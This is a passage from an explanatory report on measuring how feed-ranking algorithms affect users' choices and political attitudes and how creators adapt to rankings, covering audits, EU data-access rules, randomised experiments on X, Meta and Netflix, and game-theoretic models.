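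The result can also depend on whether amplification is measured for individuals or groups. The Twitter study found a gap between parties but no significant link between an individual politician's party and their amplification. Overlapping audiences can produce this difference. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 people without ranking and 200 with it, so each gains 100%. If they originally reached the same 100 people but ranking gives them separate audiences, their combined reach rises from 100 to 400, a gain of 300%. Two rivals with the same individual reach but no overlap in either case would go from 200 to 400 combined, a gain of 100%.

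The algorithm influenced even Twitter's chronological group, because its members saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds. The researchers expected this to make their figures too low. Milli and colleagues point to a slower version of the same problem. People follow accounts they found through the ranking, and authors learn to write what it rewards, so the chronological feed starts to resemble the ranked one over time.

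### What can go wrong during an audit

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, tried to make their accounts realistic by using a separate phone for each one and setting its apparent location to New York, Texas or Georgia. Partisan accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos for one party and then six days watching TikTok's recommendations. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material that agreed with them than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts also saw more attacks on their own party, with anti-Democratic videos appearing in 14.2% of cases, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos in 5.8%.

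The researchers tried to explain the imbalance with 48 models based on likes, views and other public figures, and none accounted for it. But they couldn't rule out that it came from differences in the supply of videos or in data that only TikTok holds. The training videos also weren't perfectly matched, because eight of the 12 Democratic sources were office holders while the Republican sources were more often independent creators.

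Only 323 of 567 runs succeeded, and after 11 November TikTok's tighter bot detection ended the data collection. The audit therefore can't show whether the imbalance outlasted the election. The accounts were only a week old and listed ages of 22 to 24, so the results may not hold for older people or established accounts.

Timing caused a different problem for Hosseinmardi and colleagues. In early 2023, their bots replayed YouTube viewing histories from 2021 and 2022, squeezing several months of activity into two or three days. YouTube may respond differently when the same videos are watched at a normal pace. The histories also came only from desktop computers, so they left out what people watched on their phones.

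Even a perfect audit would measure what users are shown, not whether their preferences changed. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 TikTok users and found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more material from their own side. That agrees with the audit, but the survey recorded only what people noticed in their feeds. To find out whether a feed changed what people want, researchers have to randomly assign real people to different feeds.

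### Access to data under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers ask operators for non-public data, such as logs of what they showed each user. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means about 45 million people, or a tenth of the EU's population, use them each month. In August 2026, the Commission also designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

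Researchers apply through an online portal to a national regulator rather than to the company. If the regulator grants them "vetted" status, it sends the company a formal request on their behalf. Their work must help people understand risks to society in the EU or assess measures against those risks, and they must promise to publish their results free of charge, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán handles most requests because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

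The procedure has started slowly. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, 103 researchers surveyed by the Irish regulator in September 2025 expected to submit 602 applications within a year. The portal opened on 28 October. The European Commission reported that by 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them.

One team applied for TikTok data on the first day. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, as the team describes in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The team had not proved that its members qualified for vetted status, or given enough evidence of data security and independence from commercial interests. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the result.

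Approval doesn't guarantee quick access. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request, the two sides may go to mediation, and researchers can lose access later if they break its terms, according to Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. Separately, on 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting the law's rules on transparency and researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). That deadline falls in mid-January 2027.

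## Testing on people with random assignment

Researchers can test whether a feed changes people by randomly assigning them to different feeds and comparing them afterwards. Random assignment means the groups start with similar tastes and opinions on average, so a large enough difference at the end is evidence that the feeds caused it. The kind of change this shows depends on what the researchers measure, since people's choices can change without a change in what they want.

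### Displayed ratings

Some recommenders show users a prediction of how much they will like an item, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. Three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) tested whether this number affects people's own opinion of the item. Participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings shifted towards the displayed predictions, which psychologists call anchoring. This effect depended on how reliable participants thought the recommender was, so they were probably treating the number as information about the programme.

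The same team (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues) later reviewed a decade of such work in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022). They found that raising or lowering the displayed prediction by one star moves people's own ratings of films, television programmes, songs and jokes by about 0.35 stars in the same direction.

Predicted ratings also affect what people will pay. In one set of experiments, participants named a price for songs, up to 99 cents, after seeing predicted ratings that the researchers had randomly raised or lowered. An extra star raised the price they offered by almost 20%. The effect was just as strong when participants had to listen to a sample first.

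Paying more for a song is better evidence of a changed preference than giving it another star, because the person spends money. If people construct their preferences when asked for them, as Slovic argued, the displayed rating may have become part of the preference. But all these experiments measured the effect within a single session, and Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has checked whether it lasts a day, a week or a month. The experiments therefore show that a displayed rating can change how people value something at that moment, but not whether it changes their tastes.

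The result also doesn't carry over to every kind of recommendation. The researchers detected no effect on later opinions when they gave people a list of recommended items without ratings. Most social media feeds are closer to such a list, since they don't tell users how much they are expected to like a post.

When a service displays predictions, anchoring biases the evidence an investigator might use. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but she sees the system's prediction of 5 and gives it about 3.7. The system's error now looks like 1.3 stars instead of 2, and her inflated rating goes into the training data for the next version. Adomavicius and colleagues tried seven ways of displaying the prediction. Graphics biased ratings less than numbers did, but no design removed the bias.

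### The prominence of titles on Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on where a service places its recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned Netflix users to eight groups of about a million people each, plus a comparison group. For five weeks, each of the eight groups saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of other titles chosen at random.

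The researchers wanted to know what people watch when a title becomes harder to find. They measured this with a diversion ratio:

diversion to title k = increase in viewing of k / total decrease in viewing of the demoted titles

Suppose 20 fewer of every 1,000 users watch the demoted titles each day. Of those 20, five watch a promoted series instead and eight watch nothing on Netflix. The diversion ratio is 5/20 = 0.25 for the series and 8/20 = 0.4 for watching nothing.

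This is strong evidence about choices but weak evidence about preferences, because the outcome is which title someone watched on a given day. A man who feels like a documentary may settle for the comedy at the top of his screen and still prefer documentaries. To detect a change in taste, Netflix would have to give all the groups the same selection again and check whether they still chose differently.

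Zielnicki and colleagues also built a statistical model of what users choose and tested it against the experiment. Its diversion ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. They then used the model to simulate other recommenders. It predicted that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended whatever was most popular, and by 4% if it went back to the type of algorithm it used about ten years ago. Nobody ran those recommenders on real users, so the figures depend on the model being right.

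The model infers each user's preferences from what they have already watched. If a user watches three cookery programmes only because they were shown to her, the model will record a new preference for cookery. When a company reports that it has measured users' preferences, an investigator should check whether it inferred them from viewing history in this way.

According to the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that 51% of the gap in viewing between people who receive a recommendation and those who don't arises because the recipients were more likely to watch the title anyway. They attribute another 42% to sending recommendations to the people who respond to them most, and only 7% to the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone. They decline to say how much better off the recommendations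 make users.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Political opinions are easier to separate from choices, because researchers can ask about them outside the feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) surveyed users this way without X's help. In 2023, users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey had 4,965 participants.

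Three-quarters of them had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the study contained two experiments. One tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the other tested the effect of switching it off for the remaining 3,759. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people assigned to switch and those assigned to stay on their original feed.

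| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

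All the effects of switching on were statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching off were. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. Each participant's score for priorities was 0, a third, two-thirds or 1, so a rise of 4.7 points is equivalent to one person in seven moving up one step.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. People seem to have changed their minds about particular issues without changing their party loyalties. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

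Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants who installed a browser extension. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and less than half as many by news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%).

The accounts people follow may explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off did not. Participants who switched it on started following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off again would therefore have removed only part of its influence. The participants who switched it off in the experiment had probably already followed such accounts while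 using it, and they kept following them.

Another possible explanation is that people who use the chronological feed react differently to what they read. They had to choose that feed deliberately, and they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to resemble each other in age, education and similar characteristics, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

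One significant result and one insignificant result may not differ significantly from each other, so the difference between the two switches needs its own test. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, the two columns of the table would add up to zero. For priorities, they add up to 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 by a rough calculation from the published figures. For the Trump investigations, they add up to 4.5 points, with a margin of about 5.4. The data therefore show a real asymmetry for priorities, but the one for the investigations could be chance.

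The experiment shows that X's algorithm changed some political attitudes in 2023, but not how long the new attitudes lasted, because the researchers asked about them only once, at the end of the seven weeks. It also doesn't show that anyone at X wanted this result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted whatever political posts drew the most engagement, and that these happened to be conservative at the time. The same kind of ranking might push opinion the other way on another service or in another country.

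### When people don't use the feed they were given

The table compares people by the feed the researchers assigned them, whether or not they used it, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. If that was true in both groups, and everyone else used the other feed, then 85% of one group and 15% of the other would have used the algorithm. That difference in use would be 70 percentage points instead of 100, which would make the measured effect smaller.

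Researchers can correct for this by dividing:

effect among compliers = intention-to-treat effect / difference in actual use

For Republican priorities, this gives 4.7 / (0.85 − 0.15) = 6.7 points. The correction also widens the 95% confidence interval, from 0.7–8.7 points to roughly 1–12 points, so the result is no more certain.

Dropping everyone who disobeyed and comparing the rest would undo the randomisation. Suppose the most liberal people assigned to the algorithm can't stand it and go back to the chronological feed. Those who remain on the algorithm will be more conservative on average than the other group, even if the feed has changed nobody's mind. Dividing avoids this problem because it still uses everyone.

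The correction assumes that being assigned to a feed affects opinions only through the feed, and that nobody does the opposite of what they are told because they are told it. It also requires an accurate compliance rate, but most participants reported their own compliance. Among participants with the browser extension, whose feeds the researchers could see, 89% were on the assigned one. With that figure, the effect on priorities would be about 6.0 points.

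An official who wants to know what would happen if people were told to change feeds, and some ignored the instruction, needs the intention-to-treat effect, while the larger estimate is the one to use for learning what the algorithm does to the people who use it.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known earlier experiments, run by academics working with Meta during the 2020 US election, found no political effects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the services. They saw more political material, more material from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil material. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

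Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. Neither change affected people's attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on about 63,000 users.

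In the most recent of these papers, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 16,000 users. For half of the users, the researchers removed posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods, which cut exposure to these sources by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes measured on either service changed, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

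But this removed very little from most people's feeds. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that a Facebook user lost about three of the 250 posts they saw each day. The experiment also counted a source as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, so any falsehoods they missed stayed in the feed. The experiment is good evidence that removing a few known untrustworthy sources for three months changes little, but it can't show what would happen if someone's whole feed changed.

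Critics have also questioned the baseline used in the Meta experiments. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to stop claims of voter fraud from spreading. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures changed the algorithmic feed during the experiment by Guess and colleagues, whose paper did not report them. In a separate Meta dataset, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after 3 November, roughly halfway through the experiment.

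Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy material than the chronological one. The emergency measures could explain part of that difference. If the chronological feed contained 100 units of such material, the algorithmic feed contained 59. If the measures cut the algorithmic feed's amount by 24%, it would have contained 59 / 0.76 = 78 units without them, which is 22% less than the chronological feed. Since the measures covered only about half of the experiment, the figure for Facebook's normal algorithm is probably between 22% and 41%.

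This calculation mixes two definitions of untrustworthy material, because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to low-rated news sites while Guess and colleagues counted posts by repeat offenders. An increase in false claims after the election could also have affected the trend. The criticism mostly concerns what the algorithm showed people, but it also applies, less directly, to the attitude results. If Facebook's normal feed affects people more than the emergency version did, comparing against the emergency version would understate the effect.

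The experiment on X suggests another reason for the null results. The Meta experiment switched an algorithm off, and doing so on X had no measurable effect either. If the woman whose feed filled up with videos about closing a local street followed six campaign accounts because of those videos, a chronological feed will still show her posts from all six. Comparing her with someone still on the algorithm can't show what the algorithm did to both of them in earlier years.

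Experiments that take people off a service altogether also cut them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that such experiments have found some political effects. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In 2020, deactivation reduced the reported vote for Trump, but the reduction fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

YouTube presents a further difficulty, because users' clicks change what it recommends to them next. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues dealt with this by building a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's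 policy views. The exposure was short, so the result is evidence against rapid conversion but weaker evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

### Reranking only the hostile posts

Switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed had less uncivil content but more political content, and the effects of such changes could cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of post in the feed. *Science* published the study in 2025.

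In one experiment, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. The extension intercepted each user's For You feed before it appeared. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, opposition to cooperation between parties and support for undemocratic practices. The extension marked any post that expressed at least four of them. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

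The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. It then moved the marked posts far down the feed for one group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91%. In a separate experiment, it added such posts to people's feeds and raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in a survey after the study and in short questions that appeared among the posts.

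| Outcome, in points out of 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a two-point change equals about three years of the long-term decline in how Americans feel about the other party. The two-point figure is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the group with fewer hostile posts and from −0.17 to −4.79 for the group with more, so both come close to zero. The evidence is stronger because the two experiments, with different participants, moved feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions.

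Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the final survey found no lasting difference in emotions, so these changes look like moods. The change in feelings towards the other party was still present the day after the study, which makes it more like an attitude, but nobody measured it a month later.

Participants were less likely to give the answers they thought researchers wanted, because 74% said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their feed, and the others guessed at changes it hadn't made.

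This small intervention affected feelings between the parties, but switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not. Different measures may explain part of the difference, since Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, while affective polarization also depends on feelings about one's own. They also selected people who identified with a party and whose feeds were at least 5% political. And a ranking that shows people both more entertainment and more activism may have effects that offset each other.

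The study shows that a ranking can affect hostility between parties by changing how many hostile posts people see. It doesn't measure how much X's own ranking contributed, because that would require comparing what people see under it with what they would see under another ranking. Milli and colleagues made that comparison and found more hostility in Twitter's engagement ranking than in a chronological feed.

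The reranking had no statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. But the experiment had only 1,256 participants, too few to detect changes in engagement of a fraction of a percent, which operators act on.

### Short trials and long lists of outcomes

Most of these experiments lasted between one session and three months, although one trial of alternative rankings ran for six months. Piccardi and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of two to two and a half points. If a feed cooled people's feelings towards the other party by 0.2 points a week, a one-week experiment would almost certainly miss the effect, but it would add up to about 10 points in a year if none of it wore off. A short trial could also exaggerate an effect, because people may react strongly to a new feed at first and then get used to it. Only a longer experiment can show whether an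 effect builds up or fades.

A null result should therefore be read with its margin of error. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect even among the people who saw the most content from untrustworthy sources, but the estimates are less precise for this group, in which an effect is also most likely. In 2020, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users saw from pages and groups.

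Measuring many outcomes creates the opposite risk. At the usual 5% level, a test has a 1 in 20 chance of finding an effect where there is none. With 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who report only the outcomes that changed can make a feed that had no effect look powerful. Registering the outcomes in advance makes this harder, and both Gauthier and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues registered their studies.

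Gauthier and colleagues also combined all their questions about policy and current events into one index. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on, and a difference that large would arise by chance only 0.4% of the time. Because they reported seven combined measures for each switch, a strict correction divides the 5% threshold by seven, to about 0.7%. The index meets this threshold, but the result for policy priorities, at 1.6%, does not. The correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes are related, as these are. Still, the claim that the algorithm moved political opinion in general is better supported than the 4.7-point effect on priorities.

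People who drop out can also distort the results. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to switch feeds left before the final survey, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. If people who hated the algorithm's politics were the ones who left, those who remained would look more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much dropout could have affected their estimates and concluded that it didn't explain the results.

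### When the system and other users respond

An operator that wants to test a new ranking usually gives it to a small share of users and leaves everyone else on the old one. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, who work at the games company Roblox, argue that such tests can give the wrong answer because the rest of the service is still adapted to the old ranking. They define the bias as:

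bias = effect measured in the test − effect of a full launch

Suppose a new ranking favours long videos, and the operator tests it on 2% of users. Creators have no reason to make longer videos for so few people, so the new ranking has few good long videos to choose from. Its model also learns mostly from how people responded to the old ranking. The test might show a 1% rise in viewing when a full launch would bring 3%, a bias of −2 percentage points.

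Zheng and Zhao describe two cases. A new thumbnail format made no significant difference in tests with two groups of users, but engagement rose after both launches. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format. Changes to a ranking algorithm showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for either case, and something else could have changed between the test and the launch, so the evidence is only suggestive.

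A small test could miss harm in the same way that it could miss improvements. If a new ranking rewards provocation, users in the test will see only the provocative posts that already exist. The ranking may look harmless, even though a full launch would give thousands of people a reason to write more of them.

One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, which is expensive. Another is to give the new version to a larger share of users in stages, including one where each version gets half, and see whether the effect grows. If it does, the effect will probably be larger at full launch than in the first test.

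Users also affect one another. If the algorithm makes a user angrier and she posts more insults, her friends will see them even if researchers put those friends on a chronological feed. This makes the two groups more alike, so the comparison understates the algorithm's effect. Twitter's long-running chronological group had this problem.

The same thing can happen across a whole service. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. Suppose an engagement ranking makes users 2 points more hostile through the order of their own feeds, and another 5 points by encouraging everyone to write nastier posts. An experiment that moves a few thousand people to a chronological feed will detect at most the 2 points, because both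 groups still read posts by people writing for the ranking. To find the other 5, researchers have to study the people who post.

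## Measuring how creators and politicians adapt to the ranking

People who want a large audience learn what kinds of posts a ranking system promotes and produce more of them. They can do this without fake accounts or purchased engagement, and usually without breaking the law. This changes which posts exist as well as the order in which they appear, so it affects even users who have switched to a chronological feed.

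### Creators competing for views

Researchers model how creators adapt to the ranking as a game. Each creator chooses what to make, trying to get as many views as possible, and the recommender determines who sees it. The game is in equilibrium when no creator could get more views by changing only their own work.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example with two creators and three users. The recommender always shows each user the item that would satisfy them most. The first creator can make item A or item B, and the second can make only item C.

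| Satisfaction from | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Item B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Item C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the first creator makes A, she reaches only user 3, and the users' total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. If she makes B, she narrowly beats C for users 2 and 3, which doubles her audience. She will therefore make B, even though total satisfaction falls to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. Every user still gets the best item available, so an auditor who checked only the ranking would find nothing wrong.

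Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's remedy ties an item's chance of appearing to how much it adds to the user's satisfaction. With two items, the weaker one appears with a probability equal to half its satisfaction score, and the better one with a probability equal to its score minus that half. The first creator would then expect 1.6 views from A and 0.7 from B, so she would make A. But the recommender would sometimes show the weaker item or nothing. If an empty slot counts as zero, total satisfaction would be about 2.1, barely higher than before.

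Creators also choose how broad an audience to aim for. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, assume that an item costs its overall quality raised to a power β. For two users with nothing in common, one item that scores q with both costs 2^(β/2) × q^β, while two items that each score q with one user cost 2 × q^β in total. The costs are equal when β is 2, and the shared item costs twice as much when β is 4. In this example, creators can all settle on the same kind of content only if β is at most 2. Above that they specialise, which lets them make a profit because they face less competition. A service can therefore fill up with niche content even if nobody designed its ranking to favour any niche.

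Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, find that randomness in the recommendations also affects what creators make, with more of it encouraging broadly appealing content and less encouraging specialisation. They propose auditing a ranking before release by simulating creators who adapt to it and examining what they make. The simulated creators know the whole audience and can make exactly what they intend, whereas real ones work by trial and error.

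### Clickbait against quality

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) let creators put effort into quality (q), clickbait (g) or both. One version of their model has these formulas:

- engagement = q + g
- benefit to the user = q − g/t + α
- cost to the creator = q + γ × g

Here t is the user's tolerance for clickbait, α is the value to the user of a post made with no effort, and γ, which is always below 1, is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality. Users ignore any post with a negative benefit.

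Suppose Ana and Ben each write an article for the same reader, and a place in the reader's feed is worth 1 to either of them. Let t = α = 1 and γ = 0.2.

| Article | Quality | Clickbait | Cost | Engagement | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ben's | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Ana's, after adapting | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

At first, Ben wins if the recommender ranks by engagement, and Ana wins if it ranks by quality or by benefit. Under random recommendations, each has an even chance. Under engagement ranking, Ana can win the place back by adding clickbait. She can add more than Ben because her article is good enough to keep the reader anyway. But the reader then gets no more from her article than from Ben's.

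This is why Immorlica and colleagues predict that better posts will also contain more clickbait. They checked the prediction on the Twitter posts that Milli and colleagues had collected, using likes to measure quality and the author's anger to measure clickbait. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed. Likes are a form of engagement, so the result may show only that angry posts attract likes.

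Random recommendations would give Ana and Ben no reason to make any effort, and the reader would get the baseline benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users are all alike and α is above zero, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than random recommendations. If users differ in their tolerance for clickbait, either method can be better for them.

The model also implies that making clickbait harder to produce can lower quality. Suppose Ana puts in as much effort as the place is worth, 1, and adds as much clickbait as the reader will tolerate, which is q + 1. She can then reach a quality of 1 if clickbait takes no effort, 0.67 if γ is 0.2, and 0.33 if γ is 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula might improve quality, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. This holds only while clickbait takes less effort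 than quality. Ranking by quality would avoid the problem, but operators can't observe quality directly.

### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-documented real case began in January 2018, when Facebook changed its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change from internal documents. Facebook's internal scoring gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five points, and a significant comment 30 points. These points were then multiplied according to how the people involved were connected.

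Suppose a political party can post either a photo of a new clinic, which would get 200 likes and four significant comments, or an attack on its opponents, which would get 50 likes and 20 significant comments. If likes and comments counted equally, the photo would score 204 points and the attack 70. Under Facebook's scoring, without the multipliers, the photo would score 320 and the attack 650, even though the party's followers respond to each post in the same way under both scoring systems.

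Some parties said they had responded to this incentive. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative, according to an internal report by Facebook researchers from April 2019. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that "you use what works". Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

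These accounts are good evidence of motive, which an outside audit could hardly provide. But the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and people who had lost reach had a reason to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, fell by 13% in the first half of 2018.

Public posts give a more mixed picture. A Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) includes an analysis by Dominik Batorski, founder of a social media analytics firm. Posts on the official page of Civic Platform, one of Poland's two largest parties, seem to have become more negative in 2015, when it lost power. Posts on the page of its main rival, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. Negative posts became more likely to get many shares after the change, so the reward for negativity may have grown even though these two pages didn't respond to it. The analysis also left out unofficial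 pages, where much of the fighting took place.

### Comparing creators before and after

In the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, insults and threats on Spanish public Facebook pages about social and political debate rose by 43%, according to figures that Hagey and Horwitz cite. Facebook's change happened during those months, but the clashes themselves could have caused the rise. To separate the two, researchers can follow the same creators before and after a change and compare them with creators whom it didn't affect:

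effect = (after − before, affected creators) − (after − before, unaffected creators)

For example, suppose the negative share of posts by a country's parties rises from 50% to 72% on a service that changed its ranking, and from 48% to 60% among similar parties on a service that didn't. The effect is (72 − 50) − (60 − 48) = 10 percentage points. Looking only at the first service would have given 22 points.

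This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking. Researchers can check whether they changed by similar amounts in the years before, but a few months of earlier data may not be enough, as Civic Platform's shift in 2015 shows. If parties copied the same posts to both services, the estimate would be too small because the comparison group would change as well.

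Adaptation is easier to measure if an operator changes the ranking for some topics or countries first. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the boost it gave to posts that people were likely to pass along a chain of reshares, but only for civic and health information. Researchers could compare health publishers with sports publishers before and after the change, although the pandemic began at about the same time and would have changed what health publishers wrote anyway.

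Studies that follow the same creators over time also miss those who start or stop posting. The far-right Polish party Confederation formed in late 2018, so it has no earlier posts to compare. Its social media chief credited Facebook with about 70% of its success in the following year's election. If calm parties stop posting and angry ones start, posts become angrier overall even though no creator has changed, so researchers should also measure the whole pool of posts.

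### Whether audiences or rankings reward outrage

Politicians might turn negative because audiences respond to outrage, however posts are ranked. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers chose the posts, so this effect didn't depend on a ranking algorithm.

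They also ran a six-week field experiment with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a random group, a browser extension hid text that an algorithm expected at least three in ten people to call toxic, about 7% of what those users would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 9%, and the number of adverts they saw there fell by 27%. An operator that removed toxic posts might therefore lose money, at least at first. This doesn't show that users want such posts, because in the survey experiment people seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though there was no such sign for profane posts.

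The field experiment suggests that a ranking could also make posts nastier even if nobody is trying to gain reach. Participants who saw less toxic material wrote 30% less of it themselves on Facebook and 25% less on Twitter, although the services had not changed how they rewarded participants' posts. Participants may have been imitating what they read, or may have had fewer insults to answer.

Audiences and rankings can both influence how creators adapt. In the clinic example, the followers supply the comments and the operator decides how much a comment counts in the ranking. Evidence would help show whether the ranking has any effect beyond the audience's.

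| Evidence | If only audiences matter | If the ranking contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra views for hostile posts when the ranking changes | No sudden change | A sudden change |
| Extra views for the same posts in a chronological feed | About as many | Fewer |
| The party's emails and leaflets | Turn negative too | Change less |
| Hostile posts after the operator stops rewarding anger | No response | A decline |

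Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction from five points to zero by October 2020, which gave researchers a chance to look for such a decline. A year later, the political party Confederation hadn't noticed much impact. This is weak evidence for the audience explanation, because it is one party's impression and angry posts could still earn points through comments. The first two comparisons need data on views, which Facebook did not publish. Researchers could now request such data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

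### Why experiments on users miss adaptation

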